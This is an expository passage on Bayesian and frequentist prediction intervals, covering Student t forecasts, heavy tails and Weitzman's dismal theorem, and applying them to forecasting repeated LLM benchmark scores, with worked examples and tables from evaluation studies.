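In the benchmark example, averaging ln p over the posterior and taking the exponential gives the same plug-in forecast that did badly above. The part of ln p that depends on the new score ỹ is −(ỹ − μ)²/(2σ²). Under the reference prior, 1/σ² has posterior mean 1/s², so the posterior average of this part is −(ỹ − 64)²/12 plus a constant. The exponential of that average is a normal curve with mean 64 and variance 6.

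The ranking reverses. With five runs, the expected reversed divergence is 0.235 nats for the plug-in forecast and 0.581 for the t distribution. With two or three runs, the t distribution now has the infinite divergence, because its variance is infinite.

Other losses lie between the ordinary and reversed divergences. For a known σ, Marchand and Sadeghkhani give the best forecast under a family of divergences, and it is a normal distribution. With five runs and σ² = 6, its variance is 7.2 under the ordinary divergence, 6.6 under the symmetric Hellinger distance, and 6 under the reversed divergence.

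The ordinary divergence is the natural choice when forecasts will be compared with real outcomes, because it corresponds to a score that anyone can calculate from those outcomes, whereas the reversed divergence requires the unknown true density. The reversed divergence could make sense when the forecast is used to generate artificial data and implausible values would cause most of the harm.

### Forecasts that improve on the t distribution

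Boisbunon and Maruyama (2013), in *Inadmissibility of the best equivariant predictive density in the unknown variance case*, call the t distribution the best equivariant forecast, meaning the best of those that shift or rescale in the same way as the data. A forecast without this property can do better. The t distribution is therefore inadmissible, which means that another forecast has an expected loss that is never higher and sometimes lower.

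When σ is known, Brown and colleagues prove that the flat-prior forecast is admissible in one or two dimensions, while Komaki had shown in 2001 that it is inadmissible in three or more. The better forecasts use priors that pull the estimated means toward a point chosen in advance. George and colleagues show that the gain is largest when the true means are close to that point, shrinks quickly as they move away, and grows with the number of dimensions.

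When σ is unknown, the t distribution is inadmissible even in one dimension. Boisbunon and Maruyama prove this for two observations, and Komaki proved it in 2007 for the limit of large samples. It is a conjecture for the sizes in between, including five runs. The prior that improves on the t distribution makes μ, given σ, a mixture of normal distributions centred on the chosen point, with standard deviations proportional to σ, so a sample mean close to that point, relative to s, provides some information about σ as well as μ.

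Boisbunon and Maruyama's simulations with two observations confirm the improvement. In one dimension, the strongest version of the prior that their proof covers saves about 0.12 of the t distribution's 0.68 nats if the true mean is exactly at the chosen point, and the gain vanishes as the mean moves away. With five runs, a forecaster who knew the mean exactly but not σ would have an expected divergence of 0.10 nats, compared with 0.22 for the t distribution. Even a perfect guess of the mean could therefore save only about 0.12 nats, and a prior that must never do worse than the t distribution would save less.

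This is a small gain for a more complicated forecast whose coverage would generally depend on μ and σ. A laboratory with no particular value in mind has little reason to give up the t distribution. A laboratory with good evidence about the mean can gain more from an ordinary informative prior, but it then loses the guarantee of never doing worse.

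## Extreme outcomes and expected values

The Student t forecast from five runs beats the plug-in forecast by about a third of a nat, averaged over many samples and outcomes. But far from the centre, the two differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. The difference matters when a decision depends on rare scores, or on an average that rare scores dominate.

### Tail probabilities

The table gives the probability that the sixth run falls outside each range.

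| Range | Distance from 64 | Plug-in | Student t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.1 to 68.9 | 2s | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| 56.7 to 71.3 | 3s | 0.27% | 5.2% |
| 54.2 to 73.8 | 4s | 0.006% | 2.2% |
| 51.8 to 76.2 | 5s | 0.00006% | 1.0% |
| 49.3 to 78.7 | 6s | 0.0000002% | 0.5% |

A score more than 4s from the mean has a probability of about 1 in 16,000 under the plug-in forecast and 1 in 46 under the t distribution. The t probability is higher because it accounts for uncertainty about σ. After five runs, there is still an 8 percent probability that σ is above 5, and if σ is 5, a deviation of 4s (9.8 points) is only 1.96σ.

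The tail probabilities also converge more slowly than the intervals as the number of runs grows. With a hundred runs, the two 95 percent intervals differ in width by less than 2 percent, but a deviation of more than 4s is still about twice as likely under the t distribution as under the plug-in distribution.

Suppose a contract costs the laboratory $100,000 if the sixth score is below 55. The expected cost is about $12 under the plug-in forecast and $1,400 under the t forecast. Both expected costs are finite because the loss cannot exceed $100,000.

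### The power-law tail and the missing moments

Far from the centre, the 1 in the bracket of the t density becomes negligible, and the density follows a power law, proportional to |ỹ − ȳ|⁻ⁿ. With five runs, doubling a large distance divides the density by about 32 and the probability of an outcome beyond that distance by about 16. By contrast, the density of a normal curve falls to about 1/3,000 of its peak at four standard deviations and one 80-trillionth at eight.

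Because of this tail, the expected value of |ỹ − ȳ|ᵐ is finite only if m is less than n − 1. With two runs, the integral for the mean behaves like ∫ (1/d) dd at large distances d, so each tenfold range of distances, such as 10 to 100 points, contributes as much as the next. The contributions from above and below the centre are both infinite, so their difference is undefined and the predictive mean does not exist. The median and all the prediction intervals still exist.

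The variance requires the integral of d² · d⁻ⁿ, which is infinite for two or three runs. With five runs the variance is 14.4. Scores more than 4s from the centre have a total probability of only 2.2 percent but account for a third of the variance. On a normal curve they would account for about a tenth of a percent of it. The fourth moment is still infinite with five runs, so a simulated estimate of the variance converges slowly.

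### Geweke's result

If the loss grows exponentially with distance, its expected value is finite under any normal forecast but infinite under the t distribution, no matter how many runs there are. The tails of the t distribution shrink only as a power of distance, which is too slow to offset exponential growth.

This case is common in economics. A standard way to describe attitudes to risk is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), under which the utility of consuming an amount C is

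U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

or ln C when η = 1. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^(−η). With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

Write Y for ln C and suppose that Y is normal with known μ and σ. Expected marginal utility is then

E[C^(−η)] = E[e^(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2),

which is finite. If σ is unknown, the forecaster has to average exp(η²σ²/2) over the posterior distribution of σ². Under the reference prior, the density of that posterior falls only as a power of σ², so the average is infinite even though every single value of σ gives a finite answer. No normal-inverse-gamma prior avoids this, because the resulting t distribution always has a finite number of degrees of freedom.

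Expected utility has the same problem. It is minus infinity for η above 1, because of the lower tail, and plus infinity for η below 1, because of the upper tail. Logarithmic utility avoids this problem because its expectation depends only on the mean of Y. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, concluded that the existence of expected utility is "fragile" with respect to the distribution and to prior information.

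In *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) propose replacing the normal curve for log consumption with a normal curve multiplied by a polynomial. This curve can fit data with many outliers, and expected utility under it is always finite. But in their example of Bayesian learning, only the polynomial's coefficients are uncertain. The scale is fixed, so the example omits the averaging over an unknown scale that keeps expected utility from being finite in the normal model.

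### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) based an argument about climate policy on the same step. He set present consumption to 1 and let e^Y be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting all climate damage.

Weitzman's argument starts from the model Y = μ + sZ, where Z has a known shape and the scale s is unknown. He loosely identifies s with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, extended to include feedbacks such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost. Using 22 published studies and a rough allowance for these feedbacks, he estimates a probability of about 5 percent that this extended sensitivity exceeds 10 °C and about 1 percent that it exceeds 20 °C, though he calls these figures extremely crude.

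Economists learn about s from n observations, starting from a prior proportional to s^(−k). If Z is normal and μ is known, log consumption has a heavy-tailed t distribution, whose density falls as |y|^(−(n + k)). (Weitzman gives it n + k degrees of freedom. The correct number is n + k − 1, but the error does not affect the argument.) A theorem by Schwarz, which the textbook *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) also cites, extends the power law to other distributions of Z. Even a bounded Z produces a heavy tail, because s has no upper bound.

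The remaining premise is that relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero, as it does under CRRA. The amount of present consumption worth giving up for one certain extra unit in the future is βE[C^(−η)], where β discounts future utility. Marginal utility grows exponentially with the size of the fall in log consumption, while the probability density of the fall declines only as a power of its size, so the expectation is infinite for any positive β.

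Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Schwarz with the power-law tail result and Geweke with the infinite-expectation result for particular distributions. Weitzman's contribution was to combine the two results and apply them to climate.

Weitzman set a floor on consumption and did not conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. He derived the floor from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade consumption against a small risk of death. With η = 2, a value of a hundred times annual consumption puts the floor at about 1 percent of present consumption, where marginal utility is 10,000 times its present level. A value of a thousand times puts it at 0.1 percent, where marginal utility is a million times as high. Under the theorem, the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption grows without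 limit as the floor approaches zero. Enough data would bring the price to its correct value for any fixed floor, but no finite amount is enough for every floor.

### Utility near zero consumption

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that CRRA utility with η above 1 makes zero consumption infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption, however small the probability of a collision, but real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

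The infinite expected value can also depend on absurdly low levels of consumption. The product of e^(η|y|) and |y|⁻ⁿ falls until |y| reaches n/η and then rises. With η = 2 and fifty observations, it starts to rise only after consumption has fallen by a factor of about 70 billion. With five observations, it starts to rise when consumption is about 8 percent of the central forecast, so the tail may still matter even with a plausible floor on consumption.

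Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts the heavy tail but caps marginal utility. In his example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T), and η is 2. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for T with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, both with about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5 °C. The table shows the expected marginal utility from his formulas if marginal utility, which is 1 without warming, stops rising at a given level of warming.

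| Marginal utility stops rising at | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20 °C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100 °C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

With a low ceiling, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure, so a heavy tail alone does not justify a stricter policy. But under the Pareto distribution, the answer depends heavily on the ceiling, even when the ceiling is set at temperatures about which nobody has any evidence.

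### The prior and the bounds

Nordhaus also questions the prior. Most knowledge of climate sensitivity comes from physics rather than repeated sampling, so there is little reason to start from a prior that allows any scale. He derives an upper bound of about 11 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, and he suggests cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C. This would remove the infinity in his version of the model. Weitzman had argued that a limit on temperature would not solve the problem, because the damage at such temperatures is almost unknown.

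A small change in the prior can make expected marginal utility infinite. If log consumption is normal with a known mean, a half-normal prior on σ gives a finite expectation when its scale is below 1/η. With η = 2, the expectation is finite for a scale of 0.4 and infinite for a scale of 0.6, although both priors can lead to nearly the same 95 percent interval.

Nordhaus looked for evidence in ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He fitted a power law and estimated an exponent of 4.2 for all declines above about 15 percent, and 2.4 for those above 70 percent. With an exponent of 3, expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's usual risk aversion. But if consumption itself follows a power law, its logarithm has an exponential tail, which is much thinner than that of a t distribution. His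 choice of a power law therefore rules out the kind of tail that Weitzman derived.

### From an infinite price to a policy

The infinite price applies only to the first small unit of consumption transferred to the future. Millner reports that Horowitz and Lange, and also Karp, object that this price is of little help in deciding how much to transfer. Once society has set aside a guaranteed amount a, future consumption cannot fall below a and marginal utility cannot exceed a^(−η), so the best transfer is less than everything.

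Millner replies that no climate policy can guarantee such a transfer, since carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. In his extension, abatement only makes extreme warming less likely. If damage grows as T^γ and the density of warming falls as T^(−g), expected welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

With γ = 2, as in Nordhaus's own climate model, and g = 2, from a theoretical distribution of climate sensitivity, η must be below 1.5. Many economists use η = 2. Millner concludes that changing the model can answer the objections based on policy and on thin tails, but the objection to the utility function holds.

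Weitzman had answered an earlier critique, Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the real willingness to pay is finite, but argued that any method of removing the infinity gives a number that depends on its details. Pindyck's example supports this argument, at least for a heavy-tailed distribution and a high ceiling.

Nordhaus distinguishes strong tail dominance, where the result does not converge as an analysis includes rarer events, from weak tail dominance, where it converges but the tail still matters a great deal. The strong form depends on unlimited marginal utility, which is hard to defend. Rejecting that assumption does not rule out the weak form or change the mathematics of the unknown scale. When losses in the tail are very large, an expected value can depend mainly on assumptions that a small sample cannot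 test.

### The tail of a benchmark forecast

The t forecast for the sixth run does not account for the limits on a percentage, but the probability it assigns to scores below 0 or above 100 is only about 1 in 10,000. Truncating the distribution at those limits lowers the variance from 14.4 to 14.1. Another remedy is to transform the scores, which matters more when they are near 0 or 100.

With only the two scores 62 and 65, the t forecast assigns a probability of 3.6 percent to impossible scores. Truncating the forecast at the limits of the scale gives a finite standard deviation of about 9 points, but this figure depends mostly on those limits. On a scale ten times as long, the same two scores would give a standard deviation about three times as large.

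A bigger reason for doubt is that the normal model was only an approximation. Sums of many small effects follow the normal curve best near its centre. The heavy tail of the t distribution accounts for uncertainty about σ, but not for runs that fail in some other way. Under the model, a sixth score of 73.8 would count as evidence of more scatter and raise s from 2.45 to 4.56. A laboratory would be wise to check first whether somebody had changed the scoring.

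Suppose that one run in a hundred crashes and scores close to zero. The probability of five runs in a row without a crash would then be 95 percent. The t forecast gives a score below 20 a probability of about 1 in 25,000, which would be about 250 times too low. In other cases its tail is too heavy, for example if the laboratory knows from earlier tests that σ cannot be much above 3.

Checking the tail directly takes a lot of data. A laboratory would need about 460 separate forecasts, each from five runs, to expect ten scores more than 4s from the mean. Without that much data, the t distribution is a reasonable guide to the 95 percent interval, and perhaps the 99 percent one. For rarer scores, the laboratory would do better to list the ways a run can fail and estimate how often each occurs.

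## Predicting the next run of the same benchmark

The five scores in the running example are fictional, but some laboratories publish scores from repeated runs of real models on the same benchmark. These scores can be used to test the t forecast. They also show how the forecast can fail even when the scores are close to normal.

### Why scores vary between runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle every run gives the same answers.

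In practice the answers often differ, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the sum, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two answers to the same question that diverge at one token, where "know" leads "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent in the first answer but trails it by 46.64 to 46.65 percent in the second. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests as a batch, and that the arithmetic can change with the size of the batch. Other users' traffic can therefore alter an answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still treats this as an open problem.

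Small differences between runs grow when a model works through a task in many steps. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agent then tried different solutions. One agent at temperature zero had a mean score of 22.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and a range of 19.8 to 25.2 percent. For an eleventh run of that agent, the t interval is ± 4.3 points and the plug-in interval is ± 3.5 points.

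How much a score varies depends on how many questions are uncertain. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the questions vary independently, the variance of the score on q questions is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / q².

Questions that the model always or never gets right add nothing to this sum. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the sample variance of 6 in the running example could come from 24 questions with a 50 percent chance each and 76 whose results never change. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports a similar split. In five runs of one model, 15 of 32 test cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. The overall score had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of 0.94.

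### An early application

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, used prediction intervals to work out how many times to repeat a benchmark. They tested six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions about compass directions. The small benchmark has 100 simple questions, such as which way a person watching the sunset is facing. The large one has 5,760 questions generated from templates. They repeated each test up to 30 times, first with default settings and then at temperature zero with a fixed seed, the starting value of the random number generator. Their interval follows the NIST formula for a future mean,

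x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′),

with x̄ for the mean of the n past runs and n′ for the number of future ones. They set n′ equal to n, so the interval forecasts the result of repeating the whole experiment. Their target was a total width below 0.01, or one percentage point.

With default settings, every model reached the target in fewer runs on the large benchmark than on the small one. On the large benchmark, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo needed at most four runs. On the small benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 7B missed the target even after 30 runs. Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed never increased the number of runs needed, and according to the paper, more than three runs are rarely necessary with those settings.

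The paper calls its method frequentist and suggests a Bayesian approach for future work. But under the reference prior, the Bayesian forecast gives exactly the same interval. Given μ and σ, the mean of n′ new runs has variance σ²/n′ instead of the σ² of a single run, so the earlier derivation now gives

x̄′ | σ, y ~ Normal(x̄, σ²(1/n + 1/n′)).

Averaging over σ² then gives a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and scale s√(1/n + 1/n′). The coverage proof also applies here, so the interval has exact coverage when the scores are normal and n is fixed in advance.

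The interval for a single future run uses n′ = 1 instead, which makes it √((n + 1)/2) times as wide as the one in the paper. After 30 runs that factor is 3.9, so if the interval for the mean of 30 more runs is one point wide, the interval for a single run is almost four points wide.

### Four targets for the same five runs

The table shows four 95 percent intervals for the running example.

| What the interval should contain | Half-width | Interval |
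|---|---|---|
| The long-run mean μ | 3.0 | 61.0 to 67.0 |
| The mean of the next five runs | 4.3 | 59.7 to 68.3 |
| The next run | 7.4 | 56.6 to 71.4 |
| All of the next five runs | 12.4 | 51.6 to 76.4 |

The first three intervals use the formula above, with n′ infinite, 5 and 1. The last is meant to contain all five scores. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability that at least one score falls outside the interval is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so if each has a 1 percent chance of falling outside, the chance that any does is at most 5 percent. The t multiplier for 99 percent is 4.604, and multiplying it by the scale of 2.683 gives a half-width of 12.4.

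This interval is wider than necessary because the five future scores share the same errors in x̄ and s, so misses tend to occur together. The documentation for *predIntNormK*, in the statistics package EnvStats, gives an exact method that Dunnett published in 1955, which produces about ± 11.2 for this example. It describes the Bonferroni version as quite satisfactory except when the sample is small, the number of future runs is large and the confidence level is low. ASTM notes that most practitioners use the Bonferroni version anyway. The interval for a single run would contain all five scores about 83 percent of the time.

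### Ten models run five times each

*HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) describes a benchmark of 28 tasks in which a model writes or checks input for particle-physics software, and a fixed program grades each answer between 0 and 1. Singh and Vempati ran ten locally served models five times each under constant settings. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.0078 to 0.0276 across models and averaged 0.0126. For a model with the average standard deviation, the 95 percent interval for one further run is ± 0.038, while the plug-in method gives ± 0.025.

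The paper's main results come from a separate run of each model, which can serve as the sixth run. The next table compares that run with the two intervals around the mean of the five repeats.

| Model | Mean of five runs | Separate run | Difference | Plug-in ± | Student t ± |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.741 | 0.793 | +0.052 | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.785 | 0.782 | −0.003 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
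| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.783 | 0.774 | −0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.783 | 0.813 | +0.030 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.759 | 0.769 | +0.010 | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.714 | 0.718 | +0.004 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.727 | 0.684 | −0.043 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Granite 4 32B | 0.698 | 0.697 | −0.001 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.658 | 0.664 | +0.006 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
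| Gemma 3 4B | 0.610 | 0.603 | −0.007 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

The plug-in interval misses two of the ten runs and the t interval misses one. These counts are consistent with the expected 1.5 and 0.5, but ten runs are too few to tell the methods apart by coverage. The miss for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B is large. Under the t forecast, a deviation at least that large has a probability of 1.6 percent for a single model, and the chance of at least one among ten models is about 15 percent.

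The t forecasts beat the plug-in forecasts by about 5.2 nats in total logarithmic score, but this evidence for them depends on a single run, that of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. On the other nine models combined, the plug-in forecasts lead by 0.2 nats.

A further check does not assume a normal distribution. If the six runs of a model are exchangeable, each has a 1/6 chance of being the highest and a 1/6 chance of being the lowest, so the separate run should lie within the range of the other five with probability 2/3. The expected number is 6.7 of the ten models, and Singh and Vempati report seven, so the separate runs show no sign of having come from different conditions.

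A laboratory could also pool the ten variance estimates. The largest is about 12.5 times the smallest, but ten samples of five with the same σ would typically show a ratio of about ten. Pooling gives an estimate of 0.0140 for σ with 40 degrees of freedom, and an interval of ± 0.031 for every model. This interval is shorter than the average t interval, but it misses two runs, those of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Gemma 4 26B. One reason to think that Gemma's σ really is larger is that the model reached its length limit and stopped early in 20 of its 140 answers.

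### Stopping when the interval is narrow

Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the interval is narrower than a chosen threshold, perhaps 0.01. This saves money when each run is expensive, but it undermines the guarantee of 95 percent coverage. The laboratory stops when s happens to be small and adds runs when s is large, so it publishes the short intervals without the long ones that should have balanced them.

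Suppose that σ is half a percentage point and that scores can take any value. The laboratory starts with three runs and adds two at a time until the interval for the mean of an equal number of further runs is less than one percentage point wide. It stops after three runs about 8 percent of the time, and the interval then contains the future mean in only 56 percent of cases. It stops after five runs about 10 percent of the time, and coverage is then 79 percent. Coverage is higher in longer experiments, and the average over all experiments is about 91 percent.

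*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, reports that this loss occurs even with independent normal data, so the cause is the stopping rule and not a wrong model. *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments* (2024) proves that, for large samples, coverage approaches the stated level as the target width approaches zero. A very small target requires many runs, by which time s is close to σ, so the theorem gives little assurance about coverage when a laboratory stops after three or four runs.

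One remedy, from Singham and Schruben in *Finite-sample performance of absolute precision stopping rules*, is to use a higher confidence level in the stopping rule. Another is to compute s from only the first few runs. In the running example, s is 2.45 after five runs. If the laboratory wants to use n runs to predict the mean of n further runs with a half-width of 2 points, it can solve 2.776 × 2.45 × √(2/n) = 2 and round up to get n = 24. It then makes the other 19 runs and updates the mean, but keeps the original s and its four degrees of freedom. The coverage is exact because the later scores affect neither the width nor the number of runs.

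The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, because the decision to stop uses only the scores and leaves the likelihood unchanged. With a proper prior, coverage averaged over that prior stays at 95 percent under any such rule. The reference prior has no such guarantee, because its exact coverage for every μ and σ depended on treating all scales alike, and a stopping target of one percentage point singles out a particular scale.

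### Identical runs

On a benchmark of 100 questions, scores can differ only by whole points. If all the runs but one have the same score and the other differs by one point, the interval is 1.2 points wide after six runs and first falls below one point after seven. So on the small compass benchmark, a laboratory can reach the target in three runs only if all three scores are identical.

If all the scores are identical, s is zero and the formula gives an interval of zero width. The reference prior actually gives no forecast in this case, because it requires at least two different scores. σ may still be positive. If σ is one point, two runs on a 100-question benchmark get the same score about 27 percent of the time, and three runs all get the same score about 8 percent of the time.

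An informative prior avoids the problem. Suppose three runs all score 64, and the laboratory uses the prior from the earlier example with its centre moved to 64 (κ₀ = 1, α₀ = 2 and β₀ = 8). The runs add nothing to the sum of squares, so βₙ stays at 8, while αₙ rises to 3.5 and κₙ to 4. The squared scale is 8 × 5/(3.5 × 4) = 2.86. With seven degrees of freedom, the 95 percent interval is 64 ± 4.0. Before the runs it was 64 ± 7.85, and after ten identical scores it would be 64 ± 2.4.

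The width of the interval depends heavily on the prior. With β₀ = 2 instead of 8, three identical scores would give ± 2.0. The laboratory should therefore base β₀ on how much other models' scores vary between runs of the same benchmark.

A prediction interval of zero width is sometimes correct. Llama 3 7B, the only model that Blackwell and colleagues ran on their own computer, always gave the same results with a fixed seed. Comparing individual answers helps distinguish this case from one where the totals match by coincidence. If three runs have the same total but different wrong answers, the results still vary by chance. If all 100 answers match in every run, the process is probably deterministic, at least on that computer.

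### Changed test conditions

The forecast assumes that the next run is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and changes that seem minor can violate this assumption. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the small benchmark 90 times through Microsoft's programming interface and 90 times through OpenAI's. The mean scores were 83.3 and 84.0 percent, respectively, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). The documentation appeared to describe the same model version, but the two interfaces use different message formats. If conditions on the servers drifted during the experiment, the runs were not independent and the p-value is too small.

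This change would hardly matter for a single run. The test result implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points between runs, so the interval for the next run is about ± 3.7 points, and a shift of 0.7 points would lower its coverage from 95 to about 93 percent. But the interval for the mean of 90 further runs is only about ± 0.55 points, which is less than the shift. Averaging over more runs narrows the interval, so a small change in conditions is more likely to push the mean outside it.

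GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large benchmark changed more, from 55 to 59 percent, when the same researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed. In Singh and Vempati's study, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.812 through a hosted service, higher than in any of the five local repeats. The plug-in interval from those repeats ends at 0.805, which would suggest that the service affected the score. The t interval extends to 0.816, so the higher score could be ordinary variation.

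Hardware can change a benchmark score even when the model and its settings stay the same. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on twelve configurations, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same on all twelve.

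A laboratory that repeats such a test on one machine might get the same score every time and forecast it with certainty, then get a very different score on another machine. Its repeats contain no information about variation between machines. They also contain none about the effect of the choice of questions, which *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) treats as a separate source of uncertainty. To forecast a score on unfamiliar hardware, the laboratory has to vary the hardware in its own tests. If the twelve configurations were a random sample of those in use, the 95 percent interval for a thirteenth would be about ± 21 points.

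## Predicting scores on new questions

Repeated runs show how much a model's score varies on one fixed set of questions. If the 100 questions in a benchmark happen to suit the model, they raise all five scores by the same amount, so s does not include their effect. The interval of 56.6 to 71.4 for a sixth run therefore should not be used for a new test with different questions, and more runs of the old test would not change that.

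Most people who use a benchmark want to know how well a model handles that kind of question in general. Sometimes, though, only the questions already in the benchmark matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions.

### Between-question and within-question variance

The usual starting point comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population of possible questions. As before, pᵢ is the probability of a correct answer to question i. Let m be its average over the population. The variance then has two parts:

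- B, the between-question variance, is the variance of pᵢ across the population.
- W, the within-question variance, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single answer to a given question.

The average score over q questions and n runs has variance

(B + W/n) / q.

More runs reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. The sample variance s² of the run scores estimates W/q, which does not include B.

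When every answer is either right or wrong, the two parts add up to m(1 − m), because one answer to a randomly chosen question is correct with probability m. Miller's standard error for a single run, √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/q), therefore includes both. One run is enough to estimate the uncertainty about new questions, but estimating B and W separately takes at least two runs.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller measured a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP after allowing for this, compared with 0.44 under the independence assumption. Repeated answers to one question are also grouped, so pooling the answers from all runs violates the same assumption. When the groups are unlabelled, Llewellyn and Gray infer them from numerical representations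 of the questions' text in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*.

### A rerun and a new test of 100 questions

Suppose the benchmark in the running example has 100 right-or-wrong questions. With scores as fractions, s² is 0.0006, so W is about 100 × 0.0006 = 0.06. The mean of 0.64 gives m(1 − m) = 0.2304, and subtracting W leaves 0.1704 for B. The choice of questions alone gives the score a standard deviation of √(0.1704/100), or 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.45 points for the variation between runs.

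A forecast for a new test contains two question-sampling errors. The old questions may have been easier or harder than average, and so may the new ones. For a single run of the new test, the variance is

(B + W/5)/100 + (B + W)/100 = 0.00182 + 0.00230 = 0.00413,

which is a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The table compares this with other targets. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| Target | Variance from the old test | Variance of the new score | Standard deviation | 95 percent interval |
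|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same questions | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | ± 5.3 |
| Mean accuracy on all such questions | 18.2 | 0 | 4.3 | ± 8.4 |
| Five runs of 100 new questions | 18.2 | 18.2 | 6.0 | ± 11.8 |
| One run of 100 new questions | 18.2 | 23.0 | 6.4 | ± 12.6 |

These intervals treat the variances as known. Estimating σ from five totals widens the first interval to ± 7.4, as before. The last interval hardly depends on σ. It would be ± 13.0 if the true σ² were 3 instead of 6, and ± 11.8 if it were 12, because a larger W means a smaller B. Uncertainty about σ causes most of the widening in the t forecast for a rerun but matters little for new questions.

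If a laboratory used the rerun interval, 56.6 to 71.4, for the new test, the new score would have about a 75 percent chance of falling inside it. With a hundred runs that had the same mean and variance, that chance would drop to 56 percent, because the rerun interval would shrink to ± 4.9 while the uncertainty about new questions would stay almost the same. Discarding four of the five runs would widen the correct interval for the new test only from ± 12.6 to about ± 13.3. Using 1,000 questions in each test instead of 100 would narrow it from ± 12.6 to ± 4.0.

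Question-level results can also improve the forecast for a rerun. Wang points out that the variance of a few run totals is an inefficient estimate because it ignores that the model answers each question independently. If the scatter comes from 24 questions that the model has a 50 percent chance each of answering correctly, the estimate of σ² from five totals has a standard deviation of 71 percent of the true value. Using the individual answers reduces that standard deviation to about 6 percent. The interval for the sixth run would then be close to ± 5.3 instead of ± 7.4. But anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a server fault, shows up only in the totals, so comparing the two estimates is worthwhile.

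### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou measured both parts of the variance for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted every problem five times under each of two prompts, and the site's judge marked each program right or wrong. The table shows four models under the more detailed prompt. The last three columns give the full width of 95 percent confidence intervals, in percentage points.

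| Model | Mean score | B | W | Pooled answers | New problems | Same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 0.184 | 0.068 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

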